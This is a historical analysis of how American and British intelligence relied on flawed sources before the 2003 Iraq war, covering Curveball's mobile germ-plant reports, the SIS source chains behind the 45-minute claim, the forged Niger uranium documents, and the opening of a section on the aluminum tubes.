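By December, McLaughlin had realized how much depended on Curveball, according to one of his aides. The aide called a meeting on December 19 to settle how much the CIA could trust the reports on mobile plants. Henoch argued that the agency should not rely on them because nobody had vetted Curveball, his information had improved suspiciously over time, and he had supplied less of it once Germany let him stay. She also told the meeting what the BND's representative had said to Drumheller. She said the evidence supporting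 Curveball showed only that he had been to a place, and that he could have found some of the rest in published material.

WINPAC's analyst answered that the reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that the fourth source corroborated them. Both women remembered a heated exchange in which each questioned the other's competence. Henoch knew how the source had been handled, and the analyst knew what the reports contained. The aide sided with the analyst, whom he regarded as the "master" of the case. Henoch recalled Pavitt telling her a day or so later that she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that analysts should do it. Pavitt did not remember the conversation but agreed with the principle. Defense HUMINT took the same position, so operations officers at both the CIA and the Defense Department were leaving the decision to analysts, who had no way of checking who Curveball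 was.

The objections were also milder in writing. In an email before the meeting, Henoch wrote that Curveball had had some access to what he described and had possibly been embellishing "a bit". The commission found the same pattern throughout the CIA, where criticism of Curveball grew milder when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the chain of command.

The aide's memorandum of December 20 gave five grounds for believing Curveball:

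- His reports were detailed and technical.
- Other intelligence confirmed the existence and layout of facilities he had described.
- American contractors had copied his design and found that it worked.
- United Nations inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation".
- A second émigré had said that Iraqis loaded munitions with germ agent from a mobile facility at an armaments center.

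The list gave Curveball's account less support than it appeared to. As at the 2001 meeting, a workable design showed only that its author was a capable engineer. Curveball had once worked for the Iraqi government and could have known where its buildings were, and at Djerf al Nadaf the pictures were evidence against his account. Only the documents and the second émigré were independent of him. The documents showed that Iraq had considered the idea in the mid-1990s, but not that anyone had built a plant. The émigré appears to have been the civil engineer who later withdrew his claims.

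The aide knew how narrow the evidence was. He told the commission that without Curveball, the case for a biological program would have had one other human source "but not much more". In the memorandum, he noted that legitimate questions about Curveball remained and that the CIA could not resolve them without meeting him. He intended to use the memorandum to brief McLaughlin, who told the commission that he did not remember hearing about the meeting.

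### The January cable and the conflicting accounts

On January 27, 2003, the CIA's officers in Germany answered the request for transcripts of Curveball's questioning. They reported that neither the BND nor anyone else had been able to verify his information, and they called him "problematical". They left the decision to headquarters but urged it to think very seriously before using unverifiable information from another service's source on such an important topic.

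The cable put the main weakness in writing nine days before Powell spoke. It did not settle the matter, because the officers in Germany deferred to headquarters and headquarters went back to WINPAC. McLaughlin remembered discussing Curveball with WINPAC's analyst in January or February and receiving strong assurances. She knew the reports as well as anyone, but she had already defended them in December, and McLaughlin needed a new opinion. On February 3 his aide asked Drumheller's division to check once more with the CIA's officers abroad. The request was mainly about where Curveball was and how people in Germany might react in the days after the speech, since the CIA wanted to avoid "unwelcome surprises", and less about whether the information was true.

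Accounts of what Drumheller told his superiors conflict. He said he crossed out the material from Curveball in the draft of Powell's speech, telephoned McLaughlin's aide, and then told McLaughlin in person that Curveball might be a fabricator. By his account, McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin told the commission that he remembered no such meeting and knew of no recommended cuts. His calendar showed a meeting with Drumheller on January 28, but he said it had concerned another subject, and a document from the time supported him. He remembered his aide once mentioning in passing that there were some issues with Curveball. He said it was inconceivable that he would have let the material into the speech if anyone had raised serious reservations.

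The night before the speech, Tenet called Drumheller to get a contact number at another foreign service. Drumheller said the call came at about midnight and that he used it to warn Tenet that the German reporting had problems. He recalled that Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet said he had called in the early evening and denied that they had discussed Curveball.

Several people support parts of Drumheller's account. Henoch and Pavitt both remembered him telling them about his conversation with McLaughlin. Another operations officer recalled Drumheller saying that the BND itself thought Curveball was a "flake". That officer said he emailed the concern to another of McLaughlin's aides, who did not remember it. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but not that he had heard the full case against Curveball.

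Prados is harsher on McLaughlin and Tenet and finds their denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The surviving messages prove that McLaughlin's office knew the BND could not verify the story. The claim that anyone used the word "fabricator" to McLaughlin rests on Drumheller's memory and on what he told colleagues. Even if no one did, McLaughlin and Tenet could have known that the CIA had never questioned its main witness.

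### Powell's speech and the recall

Powell had spent several days at CIA headquarters with his staff trying to remove every doubtful claim from the speech. The *Case Study* found no evidence that anyone told him about the doubts over Curveball, and nobody told him that the major was a fabricator. The day before the speech, the doctor who had met Curveball read the draft and wrote to the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force. He described the hangover, asked how thoroughly anyone had vetted Curveball, and pointed out that the defector quoted in Vanity Fair had been found to be a fabricator. The deputy chief replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, though he agreed they owed someone a warning if the doctor had honest doubts. They met that evening, and the deputy chief took the matter no further. He later explained that his superiors and the analysts had heard the doctor's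 objections many times. He took the remark about the fabricator for exaggeration and assumed WINPAC would have known about any formal notice.

Powell spoke on February 5, 2003, and cited all four sources. He said that the major had "confirmed" the mobile facilities.

After the invasion, American and allied troops found two trailers in Iraq that looked something like the germ-weapon plants Curveball had described. The CIA showed him photographs in April, and he pointed out components similar to those in his description. In May the CIA published a paper calling the trailers probable germ-weapon plants. The trailers seemed to confirm his account, but they had been identified as germ-weapon plants partly because they resembled what he had described. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

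Analysts who went to Iraq that summer began to doubt the trailers and Curveball. The people he had named as colleagues consistently denied knowing anything about a mobile program, and none of its supposed designers knew who he was. By the end of October 2003, these analysts had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that Curveball's reports were "all false". The CIA's managers and other WINPAC analysts continued to support him. The agency's inspector general found that managers wanted to wait until the search in Iraq was finished and hoped to question Curveball themselves, and that WINPAC's analysts were sharply divided. Some of those analysts said that managers also worried about how reversing their position would look to the CIA's leaders and to policymakers.

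In late November Tenet personally asked for access to Curveball. The head of the BND agreed in December, although several of his senior officers threatened to resign over it. By January 2004 the CIA had Curveball's travel records, and most of its analysts had lost confidence in him. Tenet was briefed on the findings on February 4. When the CIA first interviewed Curveball in March, he could not or would not explain the wall. In May 2004, fourteen months after the invasion, the CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all 101 of his reports.

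## Mobile laboratories and the 45-minute claim in British assessments

Britain received Curveball's claims from the BND in early 2000, and for two years the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) passed them on to ministers as unconfirmed. In its public dossier of September 2002, the British Government said that recent intelligence "confirms" Iraq's mobile plants. It also claimed that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological agents and could deploy some such weapons within 45 minutes. Those two claims relied heavily on informants for Britain's own Secret Intelligence Service (SIS).

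### From "uncorroborated" to "confirms"

United Nations inspectors reported in January 1999 that Iraq had "once considered" mobile plants for making germ agents. When the JIC took up Curveball's reports on April 19, 2000, it gave as its own judgment that Iraq "seems to be exploring" mobile facilities, and attributed to him the stronger claim that production had started. According to the Committee of Privy Counsellors, he had described six plants, one of them still under construction. Three were supposedly working by March 1999, and one site had reportedly made 20 to 30 metric tons of material in four months.

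According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002* (2016), the JIC was still cautious in May 2001, describing its knowledge of Iraqi programs since 1998 as "patchy" and citing "liaison reports" of at least six mobile germ plants. The reporting on mobile laboratories had also mentioned chemical production. British technical experts doubted this because they thought mobile units were more likely to fill chemical munitions than to make the agents, and the JIC appears to have set the chemical claim aside. It kept the germ plants in its assessment, although the doubts about chemical production were some reason to doubt the germ plants too.

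By March 2002 the JIC counted seven mobile plants, six on roads and one on rails. It still noted that the intelligence was uncorroborated but called it technically credible, though an invented design can be technically credible too. In May 2001 the JIC had thought that Iraq could produce germ agents within weeks of deciding to, but now its key judgment was "within days". When it reviewed its old assessments in December 2004, it traced the shorter estimate to the reports of mobile plants and to evidence, mostly pictures, that Iraq had refurbished a former germ-weapon facility. Ministers had not been warned that this judgment rested partly on Curveball's uncorroborated reports.

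### The message of April 2002

A month later, a second foreign service sent the CIA the message mentioned earlier, in which it doubted Curveball himself but was inclined to believe much of his reporting. The Robb-Silberman commission's *Case Study* describes the message but does not name the service. SIS was receiving Curveball's reports at the time, but so were other services, so this does not show that SIS sent the message.

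An intelligence service can reasonably distrust a man but believe his story if it has other evidence for it. The CIA therefore needed to know why this service believed Curveball's story. If the service had its own source on the plants, its opinion was valuable evidence. If it only found his description of the machinery plausible, it was repeating a judgment that the CIA and the JIC had already made from the same reports, and its doubts about his behavior were the only new information in the message.

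### What the new informant had reported

In September 2002 Britain obtained a report that seemed to supply the missing corroboration. It came from an established and reliable source, who was quoting a new informant, known as a sub-source. The sub-source described mobile fermentation systems, which grow microbes in tanks, and said they were for the Iraqi military. Their stated purpose was to make single-cell protein, a food supplement for animals and people. He suspected another purpose but did not connect the systems with biological warfare. British analysts did, because such equipment could also grow biological warfare agents.

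The JIC stayed fairly close to this on September 9, writing that Iraq had developed fermentation systems for the military that could be mounted on road trailers or rail cars, and that these "could produce BW [biological warfare] agent". In its dossier of September 24, the Government wrote that recent intelligence "confirms that the Iraqi military have developed mobile facilities". Blair told the House of Commons the same day that United Nations inspectors had discovered Iraq "was trying to acquire" mobile biological weapons facilities, though the inspectors had written only that Iraq once considered them. He also said that present intelligence confirmed Iraq now had them.

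The Committee thought the new informant had provided "a degree of corroboration". He supported Curveball's claim that Iraq had movable fermentation equipment, but analysts still depended on Curveball for the disputed claim that Iraq was using it to make germ weapons. The informant's report had also reached London second-hand, through an established source who was quoting him for the first time, and that source's good record was little guide to the informant's reliability. Mobile equipment was also not suspicious in itself. Iraq later declared several mobile facilities to United Nations inspectors, who judged that none of them were connected to germ agents.

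In the earlier invented example, one report from a possible fabricator raised the probability that the plants existed to about 66%. An independent witness who had seen germ agents made on trucks, and who was as reliable as the honest sources in that example, would raise it to about 89%. A report of army fermenters for making protein is weaker evidence, because Iraq might have had them even if it had no germ plants. If such a report were, say, one and a half times as likely if the plants existed as if they didn't, the probability would rise only to about 75%. That rise would justify some extra confidence but would be too small to justify the word "confirms".

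The informant's account also resembles one that the Americans used. One of the four sources that Powell cited had reported fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, and WINPAC had relied on him to defend Curveball. The CIA later found that he had received the information from someone else. The British and American accounts may be the same report. If so, Washington and London shared both Curveball, their main source on the mobile plants, and the report that each thought supported him.

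### The missing detail about slurry

SIS did not question Curveball until early 2004. Sir Richard Dearlove, then its Chief, told the Committee that SIS had verified that Curveball had worked in an area where he would have had access to the sort of information he claimed to have. This check established less than it seemed to, because Curveball had been only a junior trainee.

When SIS officers finally met Curveball, they found an important technical error in the BND's reports to London. The plants he described would have made a wet slurry, which does not keep as long as dried agent. Iraq could not have stockpiled it for long and would have had to run the plants shortly before an attack. SIS concluded that their most likely purpose was "breakout" production, meaning that Iraq would keep the plants ready and start making agents when it decided it needed them.

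This difference mattered because the JIC had told ministers in March 2002 that Iraq already had germ agents available, either from before the Gulf War or from more recent production. All its assessments that Iraq was producing such agents relied on the mobile plants. The Committee found that if the process had been reported correctly, the main evidence for recently made stocks would not have existed. Even if Iraq had made those 20 to 30 tons by early 2000, ministers would have had little reason to expect the material to be usable in 2002.

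Correcting the detail would have reduced the harm Curveball did in London, because the story as he told it did not support the JIC's conclusion. SIS could have found the mistake by asking him a few technical questions, but the BND refused it access to him. The correction would not have exposed Curveball as a fabricator, since the BND could have passed on an invented story accurately.

The Committee still thought it reasonable for the JIC to have mentioned reports that Iraq was seeking mobile plants. In July 2004 it attributed the need to withdraw part of the reporting to "misunderstandings" rather than to the fact that the source was a refugee. By then the CIA had concluded that the source, Curveball, was a fabricator and had recalled all his reports, but SIS had not done the same. In June a senior SIS officer told Blair's office that it was "premature to conclude" that all of Curveball's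 intelligence must be discounted. Both services had now questioned him, and they officially disagreed about him for about four months.

SIS withdrew Curveball's reports on September 29, 2004, citing "irreconcilable inconsistencies" in his account of the production process. According to the Iraq Inquiry, SIS's letter to the Foreign Office added that it was no longer clear whether he had ever told the BND that he believed the system was for biological weapons. This is hard to reconcile with BND officials' statements that he had described trucks for making germ agents, although they agreed that he never claimed to have seen an agent made. If SIS's doubt was justified, both Curveball and the new informant had described equipment and left others to infer what it was for.

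### The 45-minute claim

The dossier's best-known claim did not come from an ally. On August 30, 2002, SIS issued a report from one of its own sources, who was passing on information from a sub-source. It quoted a senior Iraqi officer and gave the time needed to move chemical and biological munitions into place for an attack as 20 minutes on average and 45 at most. The claim then changed in two steps:

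- On September 9 the JIC wrote that such munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20-45 minutes".
- On September 24 the Government wrote in the dossier that Iraq's forces could deploy some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order to use them.

The officials who drafted the JIC's assessment did not know which munitions the report referred to, or where soldiers would move them from and to. They concluded that these were probably short-range battlefield munitions, which soldiers would carry from forward stores to nearby units. A military expert would have found 45 minutes normal for this, or even a little slow. But the drafters left this interpretation out of both documents, and some newspapers took the claim to be about ballistic missiles. Blair said he learned only after the war that it should have been taken to mean battlefield weapons.

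The Committee concluded that the JIC should not have used the report without stating what it was believed to refer to. One witness suggested it would have been more accurate to say that a source "has claimed" some weapons "may be" deployable within 45 minutes, but that the type of weapon and the circumstances of its use were unclear. The Committee read several hundred JIC assessments on Iraq and found few mistakes of this kind. It thought the JIC had generally reported its raw intelligence correctly.

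Tenet, at the CIA, may have been more skeptical. The journalist Bob Woodward quotes him in *Plan of Attack* (2004) dismissing the 45-minute claim with an obscenity. When the Committee asked Dearlove about this, he said SIS had no record of any negative comment from the Americans. The Committee also asked Tenet, who had not answered by the time he resigned. If he did doubt the claim, his doubt does not seem to have reached the people in London who could have acted on it.

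SIS first met the sub-source in 2004. On June 2 it told the Foreign Office that the meeting had cast doubt on his intelligence, and called this a "snag". Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary, thought the word "a very major understatement". Tim Dowse, who by then headed the Assessments Staff, told Blair's office that JIC assessments had drawn on five of the sub-source's reports. He thought the reports had increased the JIC's confidence that Saddam had chemical and biological weapons and was prepared to use them, but that only the 45-minute detail depended on them.

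SIS withdrew all reporting from this chain on September 28, 2004. It suspected that the source had coached the sub-source, that the sub-source had made things up, or that the source had misreported what he said. The source was SIS's own, so SIS could not blame another service for refusing access. Yet before the war it knew no more about the sub-source than about Curveball.

### The two reports that SIS withdrew in July 2003

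On September 11, 2002, SIS issued a report from a source it described as "a new source on trial". The source said Iraq had accelerated its production of chemical and biological agents and built more facilities. He was relaying the words of someone inside the program, but SIS did not make clear to its readers that it had no direct contact with that person. Dearlove telephoned John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, about the report that day. Dearlove briefed Blair the next day, stressing the report's potential importance but adding that the source was unproven.

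The report came too late for the JIC's assessment of September 9, but Scarlett and Julian Miller, Dowse's predecessor, relied on it for the dossier's judgment that Iraq had "continued to produce chemical and biological agents". To protect the source, SIS showed the report only to a few named officials, who did not include Brian Jones, the head of the Defence Intelligence Staff's experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Jones thought the dossier too certain about chemical weapons, but his superiors thought the report, which he had not seen, justified the dossier's wording. The Committee later concluded that he had been right to object and that his staff should have seen the report.

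A second report from the same source, issued on September 23, described nerve agents in containers that included "linked hollow glass spheres". One recipient pointed out that this closely resembled the chemical weapon in the film *The Rock*. By December some SIS officers doubted the source. By mid-February 2003 SIS knew that he had been lying to it for some time, but it did not tell Blair's office before the invasion in March.

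Instead, SIS circulated the reports more widely. On April 3, after Scarlett had asked how reliable the sourcing was, SIS reissued the two as a single report, with a comment about the film. It described the man as a new source "with whom contact has now ceased", but did not indicate that he had lied. SIS also prepared a summary for recipients who included selected foreign partners. An ally that received the summary could easily have taken it as British confirmation of its existing beliefs about Iraq.

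SIS met the supposed insider in June 2003. He denied supplying any of the information, and SIS concluded that its source had been a fabricator from the start. It withdrew the source's reports on July 29, in a memorandum that the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* describes in detail. SIS wrote that the withdrawal did not "necessarily invalidate their contents", some of which "chimed with other reporting". But a fabricator who knows what a service expects to hear will often match its other reports, so the match was a poor reason to keep believing these. Earlier in July, one SIS officer had written that the withdrawal should not spread skepticism about the service's other reports on chemical weapons.

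The memorandum went to most of the original recipients, but not to the prime minister's office or that of Gordon Brown, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, whose private secretary had received the second report. Blair told Parliament in July 2004 that he had learned of the withdrawal through the Butler Review, the inquiry by the Committee of Privy Counsellors. Geoff Hoon, the Defence Secretary, gave the same answer, although his office had received the memorandum. Straw learned of the withdrawal in September 2003, when SIS asked his permission to show the reports to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee the agencies.

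Dearlove had told that committee of the withdrawal in July. The committee's September report said that it had seen the restricted intelligence and understood why officials had relied on it, but did not mention the withdrawal. Nobody told Lord Hutton, who was then investigating the controversy over the 45-minute claim, and Blair and Scarlett both gave evidence to him after the withdrawal. A senior SIS officer later explained the failure to tell Blair's office by saying that withdrawal notices "are not major new intelligence". The Inquiry held Dearlove mainly responsible, saying that he should have made sure ministers knew.

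SIS and the Assessments Staff also disagreed about whether the dossier had drawn on the two withdrawn reports. In April 2003 a senior SIS officer told Scarlett that it had not. In July another SIS officer complained that the Assessments Staff continued to claim, "wrongly", that they had used the first report. Both later inquiries found that the drafters had relied on it. While SIS believed otherwise, it had little reason to warn ministers that one of their public claims had lost much of its support.

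### How far British and American sources overlapped

Curveball was the most important source the two governments shared. Britain did not use the defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress, whom Defense HUMINT had declared a fabricator in May 2002. His report reached SIS, but according to a note by Scarlett that the Iraq Inquiry quotes, SIS never issued it to British readers, so it affected neither the JIC's assessments nor the dossier. The 45-minute report and the two reports of September 2002 came from SIS's own source chains. The overlap was therefore partial, and removing Curveball's reports from British files would not have corrected the errors about chemical weapons.

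| Reports that SIS withdrew | How they reached SIS | When SIS first met the supposed witness | Date of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball on mobile plants | Through the BND | Early 2004 | September 29, 2004 |
| The 45-minute report and others from its chain | Through an SIS source quoting a sub-source | Shortly before June 2004 | September 28, 2004 |
| Reports of September 11 and 23, 2002 | Through a new source quoting a supposed insider | June 2003 | July 29, 2003 |

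These chains were separate, but SIS had not met the supposed witness in any of them before the war. The Committee traced part of the problem to budget cuts in the mid-1990s, when SIS merged the officers who checked reports into the teams that produced them and increasingly gave the checking to junior staff. Dearlove defended the change as a way of making each team answerable for accuracy as well as output. He said SIS had introduced tougher checks between 1999 and 2001 but lacked the resources to apply them at once to every case. A service that checks poorly can let through errors from several unrelated informants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the service had examined each of them properly.

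SIS had five main sources of its own on Iraqi chemical and biological weapons. After the war it still regarded two of them as reliable, and their reports had tended to be less worrying than those from the sources it came to doubt. The JIC could have asked before the war why its sources differed. Its members maintained in December 2004 that many of their judgments would have been reasonable even without the withdrawn reports, because United Nations inspectors had never accounted for all of Iraq's old weapons. That argument gives some support to the suspicion that Iraq had kept old stocks, but not to the claims about new production, because the inspectors' records could not show what Iraq had made after they left in 1998.

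## The forged Niger documents

The British dossier of September 2002 also claimed that Iraq had sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa". Four months later President George W. Bush repeated the claim in his State of the Union address and attributed it to the British government. The CIA had its own reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq uranium, but these turned out to be based on forged documents. It is still disputed whether the British evidence came from the same forgeries.

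### A story built around a real visit

The forged papers described a July 2000 agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium a year. The material was yellowcake, a concentrate made from uranium ore, which a country has to process much further before it can make a bomb. According to a CIA handbook, 500 tons was enough for fifty nuclear devices, and the Department of Energy thought it was far more than even a robust weapons program would need.

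The story was plausible because Iraq had bought uranium ore from Niger in the late 1970s. Iraq later produced its own, but according to the Committee of Privy Counsellors, the 1991 war severely damaged the plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supervised the dismantling of what remained. The IAEA regularly inspected the uranium Iraq still had, so a secret program would have needed a supply from abroad.

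Wissam al-Zahawie, Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican, did visit Niger in February 1999, and Western intelligence services knew about the trip. American analysts later noticed that the reports of a uranium deal matched what they already knew about his travels. The match was weak evidence of a deal, because a forger who had heard about the visit could have built a story around it.

### Three reports from one foreign service

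The CIA issued reports on the deal in October 2001, February 2002 and March 2002. All three were based on information from one foreign intelligence service. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* describes the service as "widely reported to be Italian intelligence". The service did not tell the CIA how it had obtained the information. When the CIA asked for more in early 2002, the service had nothing to add but still considered its source reliable.

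The State Department's intelligence bureau found the first report "highly suspect". A French-led consortium ran Niger's uranium mines, and the bureau's analysts doubted that Niger would want to make such a sale or could hide such a large shipment. Analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the deal possible, and they were more impressed by the second report because it included the "verbatim text" of the agreement.

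At first the CIA acknowledged how little evidence it had. On February 14, 2002, it wrote that the information on the contract came "exclusively" from one foreign intelligence service's report, according to *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, a 2003 cover note from the Office of the Vice President. Vice President Dick Cheney had asked about the deal, and the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador with contacts in Niger, to make inquiries.

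Wilson spoke to a former prime minister who knew of no uranium contract with Iraq but recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium sales. According to Wilson, the two sides never discussed what the phrase meant. A CIA officer thought this partly confirmed the foreign service's reports, while a State Department analyst thought Wilson's findings supported the bureau's doubts. The former prime minister's account was independent of the forged papers, but it was evidence only of what he had guessed the Iraqis wanted.

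The CIA's warning about a single source had faded by October 2002. That month's National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake". It attributed the report of a Niger deal to a foreign intelligence service and mentioned other reports about Somalia and possibly the Democratic Republic of Congo. The agencies left uranium out of the key judgments because they did not think it central to the nuclear case. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the African claims "highly dubious", but an editing mistake put its dissent about sixty pages away from the claims.

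The Department of Energy gave the claims more weight. It doubted that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges but still believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and the *Case Study* found that it based this belief partly on the uranium reports. The forgeries therefore helped keep one of the main skeptics about the tubes in agreement with the majority.

### Papers that the CIA did not examine

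On October 9, 2002, about a week after the agencies issued the estimate, a journalist from the Italian magazine Panorama brought the papers to the American embassy in Rome to have them authenticated. The journalist's source wanted 15,000 euros for their publication. The embassy sent the papers to the State Department and showed them to CIA officers, who did not keep copies or send any to headquarters because the papers were already on their way to Washington.

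A State Department analyst became suspicious almost at once. According to one paper in the package, Niger's embassy in Rome was coordinating a joint military campaign against the world's major powers, in which Iraq and Iran would take part. That paper had the same stamp as the uranium papers, so he suspected them all. The department offered copies to other agencies at a meeting on October 16. A CIA officer apparently took a set and filed it in a vault without showing it to the analysts.

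The CIA's analysts believed they already had the verbatim text, so they did not ask for the papers. A transcription leaves out letterheads, stamps and signatures, where a forgery is often easiest to detect, but it can preserve errors in the text. One of the three reports gave July 7, 2000 as a Wednesday, when it was a Friday. Checking the date against a calendar could have exposed this error months before the papers arrived.

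The analysts obtained copies only on January 16, 2003, after the State Department analyst had told colleagues that the agreement was probably a hoax. They noticed some inconsistencies and sent the papers for translation. The translation took until February 7 and removed some other signs of forgery.

In mid-January the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what evidence there was for a nuclear program besides the aluminum tubes. The CIA's WINPAC analysts still cited "fragmentary reporting" on Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa and did not mention the doubts about the documents. One analyst later said he would not have included uranium in the CIA's best evidence but had lowered his standard when asked what else there was.

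### "The British government has learned"

The CIA had persuaded the White House to drop a similar claim from an October speech. Tenet telephoned the deputy national security adviser because his analysts considered the reporting weak. The agency also told the White House that the story was "overblown" and that it had told Congress it disagreed with the British. McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, had told senators that the British had "stretched a little bit" on this point.

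On January 28, 2003, Bush nevertheless told Congress that the British government had "learned" that Saddam "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". The *Case Study* found that nobody in the intelligence agencies had asked the White House to remove the line. Tenet testified that he had never read the speech. WINPAC's director had discussed the wording with a White House official, and both said they had not talked about whether the claim was credible. They preferred to cite the British because the British dossier was public and the American reports were secret.

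A listener could have taken the sentence as evidence from a second government. In December the State Department had publicly accused Iraq of concealing "efforts to procure uranium from Niger", and now the president was citing Britain for much the same claim. A second report should raise confidence only if it is not a copy of the first. Listeners could not tell whether the British claim was a copy, and they did not know that the CIA had thought it exaggerated.

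Britain had also consulted the CIA before publishing its dossier. According to the Committee of Privy Counsellors, the CIA advised against suggesting that Iraq had obtained uranium but agreed that there was evidence it had tried. Much of the CIA's evidence on Niger consisted of the three reports based on the forgeries. The CIA's agreement could reassure the British about publishing the claim, which Bush later cited. Even if Britain had good evidence of its own, the CIA's agreement and Bush's endorsement added little to it.

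### The finding of forgery and the recall

After the State Department made its accusation, the IAEA asked for the evidence on January 6, 2003. The United States handed over the documents on February 4. The IAEA compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and interviewed Iraqi officials, and on March 3 it told American diplomats in Vienna that the documents were forged. It announced its finding to the UN Security Council on March 7.

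The *Case Study* lists several of the mistakes. The agreement cited an out-of-date legal provision as its authority, and the papers gave officials and government bodies the wrong titles. They also gave Wednesday as the day for a date that fell on a different day of the week. Finding these mistakes did not require secret information, although having real letters from Niger for comparison helped.

The CIA accepted the IAEA's conclusion and decided that its own three original reports were also unreliable, because they were based on the same papers. It recalled them in early April, after the invasion had begun, explaining that the foreign service "may have been provided with fraudulent reporting". In a memorandum on June 17, its analysts told Tenet that they no longer had enough other evidence to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. The memorandum did not circulate outside the agency,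 so other readers of the estimate did not learn from it that the CIA had dropped the wider claim.

### Which governments had the reports or the papers

| | Reports of a deal or an attempted purchase | The papers themselves |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Three from one foreign service, October 2001 to March 2002 | From an Italian journalist, October 2002 |
| Britain | From "additional sources" during 2002 | Says it learned in early 2003 that others had them |
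| France | Told American diplomats in November 2002 that it had information | Used them for its first assessment; date of receipt unclear |
| Italy | Widely reported to be the service that informed the CIA | Its military intelligence service denied supplying them |
| IAEA | Asked for evidence in January 2003 | From the United States, February 2003 |

The IAEA said "a number of States" had provided the documents, so at least one government besides the United States had passed them on.

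Italy's role remains disputed. The newspaper La Repubblica alleged that Italy had given the papers to the United States and Britain knowing they were forged. SISMI, the Italian military intelligence service, had told the IAEA that it neither produced nor supplied them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Italian Denies Link to Niger File*. The denial, as quoted, does not address whether SISMI sent the CIA reports based on the documents.

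France's role is better documented. In November 2002 a French official told American diplomats that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, though none had been shipped. This looked like confirmation from a government that was resisting the American case for war. On March 4, 2003, the Americans learned that France had based its first assessment on the same forged papers. The website Talking Points Memo argued that the French, Italian and American reports of the sale all came from the forgeries, while conceding that the United States had some other grounds for suspicion.

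### The British defence and its critics

The Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded in July 2004 that the British claim was "well-founded". It also concluded that Bush's sentence was well-founded "by extension", though this followed from its judgment of the British evidence and added nothing new. It described three sets of intelligence:

- Britain knew that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in early 1999.
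- Further sources reported in 2002 that the purpose of the visit was to negotiate a purchase of uranium ore, though they disagreed about whether Iraq had secured a deal.
- Separate intelligence indicated that Iraq had asked about buying ore in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1999.

The Committee added that the forgery did not undermine Britain's assessment, because Britain did not have the forged documents when it made it. This does not follow, since the CIA did not have the documents either when it received its three reports, yet all three were based on them. Britain's evidence was unaffected by the forgery only if its sources had not drawn on the documents, directly or through someone else.

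Everyone accepts that the visit took place, but its purpose is disputed. Iraq told the IAEA, before being shown any details of the alleged contract, that al-Zahawie had gone to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. The IAEA read extracts from his travel report, which did not mention uranium, and interviewed him. He did not seem to be under particular pressure to hide anything. Iraq had an obvious interest in this version, and the IAEA told the Committee that it could not demonstrate that Iraq had never sought uranium.

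The Committee found the British intelligence credible because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. That is a fair reason to suspect that an Iraqi visitor wanted uranium, but many people could suspect this without knowing what he had discussed. The JIC had already drawn this inference in December 2000, and Niger's former prime minister drew a similar one about the delegation he met. An informant might have done the same and reported his guess as fact. Several informants could make the same wrong guess, even if they were all independent of the forger.

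The Niger forgeries affect the intelligence on Congo less than any other part of the British case, because that intelligence concerned another country. It supports the dossier's broad wording about "Africa", but not the claim about the visit to Niger. The CIA also had a report about Congo, but by June 2003 it did not think its remaining evidence was enough to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

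The dispute is therefore mainly about the additional sources of 2002. *The 'uranium from Africa' claim*, by Lynne Jones MP, records the government's statement that it had evidence from "the intelligence service of another Government" and that the forgery did not affect this evidence. Britain could not share the information without the originator's express consent, according to *The Report* of the Iraq Inquiry. A chronology by the Parliament of Australia records that in September 2003 SIS still believed, based on "a second independent source", that Iraq had tried to negotiate a purchase.

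SIS held to this view six months after the IAEA exposed the forgery, when it had good reason to check whether its source was affected. The Committee also knew about the forgery and, unlike the critics, had seen the classified reports. But in its published account it does not identify the additional sources, explain how they learned the purpose of the visit, or say whether anyone traced their information back to its origin. This matters because, as the French case shows, a foreign service could have relied on the forged papers without telling Britain. The public evidence is not enough to establish whether the British sources were independent of the forgeries.

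In January 2003 a foreign service told the CIA it had information that Iraq had tried to obtain uranium from Niger in 1999. On February 3 the CIA asked the service to confirm that the information had not come from another country's service, and the service replied that it was of "national origin". If true, this answer ruled out a report copied from an ally, but the service could still have obtained the forged documents through its own agent.

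## How American and British analysts read the aluminum tubes

Unlike the mobile plants and the Niger contract, the aluminum tubes were real. American agencies had samples, and the IAEA inspected the shipment they came from. Analysts agreed on the tubes' size and material but disagreed about what Iraq wanted them for. Most American agencies concluded that Iraq would use them to enrich uranium for a bomb, while the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) in London left the question open.

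### The order and the seizure

David Albright (2003), in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, reconstructed Iraq's order for the tubes partly from interviews with people who had handled it. Albright's institute, which studies nuclear proliferation, had publicized experts' doubts about the tubes in 2002, so he was a party to the dispute. By his account, Iraq's arms-procurement agency set out in 2000 to buy 60,000 tubes. A Baghdad trader passed the order to a company in Jordan, which used an Australian supplier to place it with a factory in China. The price was about $15 a tube. Roughly 2,000 tubes left Hong Kong in late May 2001, and Jordan seized them after they arrived. Iraq kept looking for other suppliers, and by November British intelligence indicated that it wanted 100,000.

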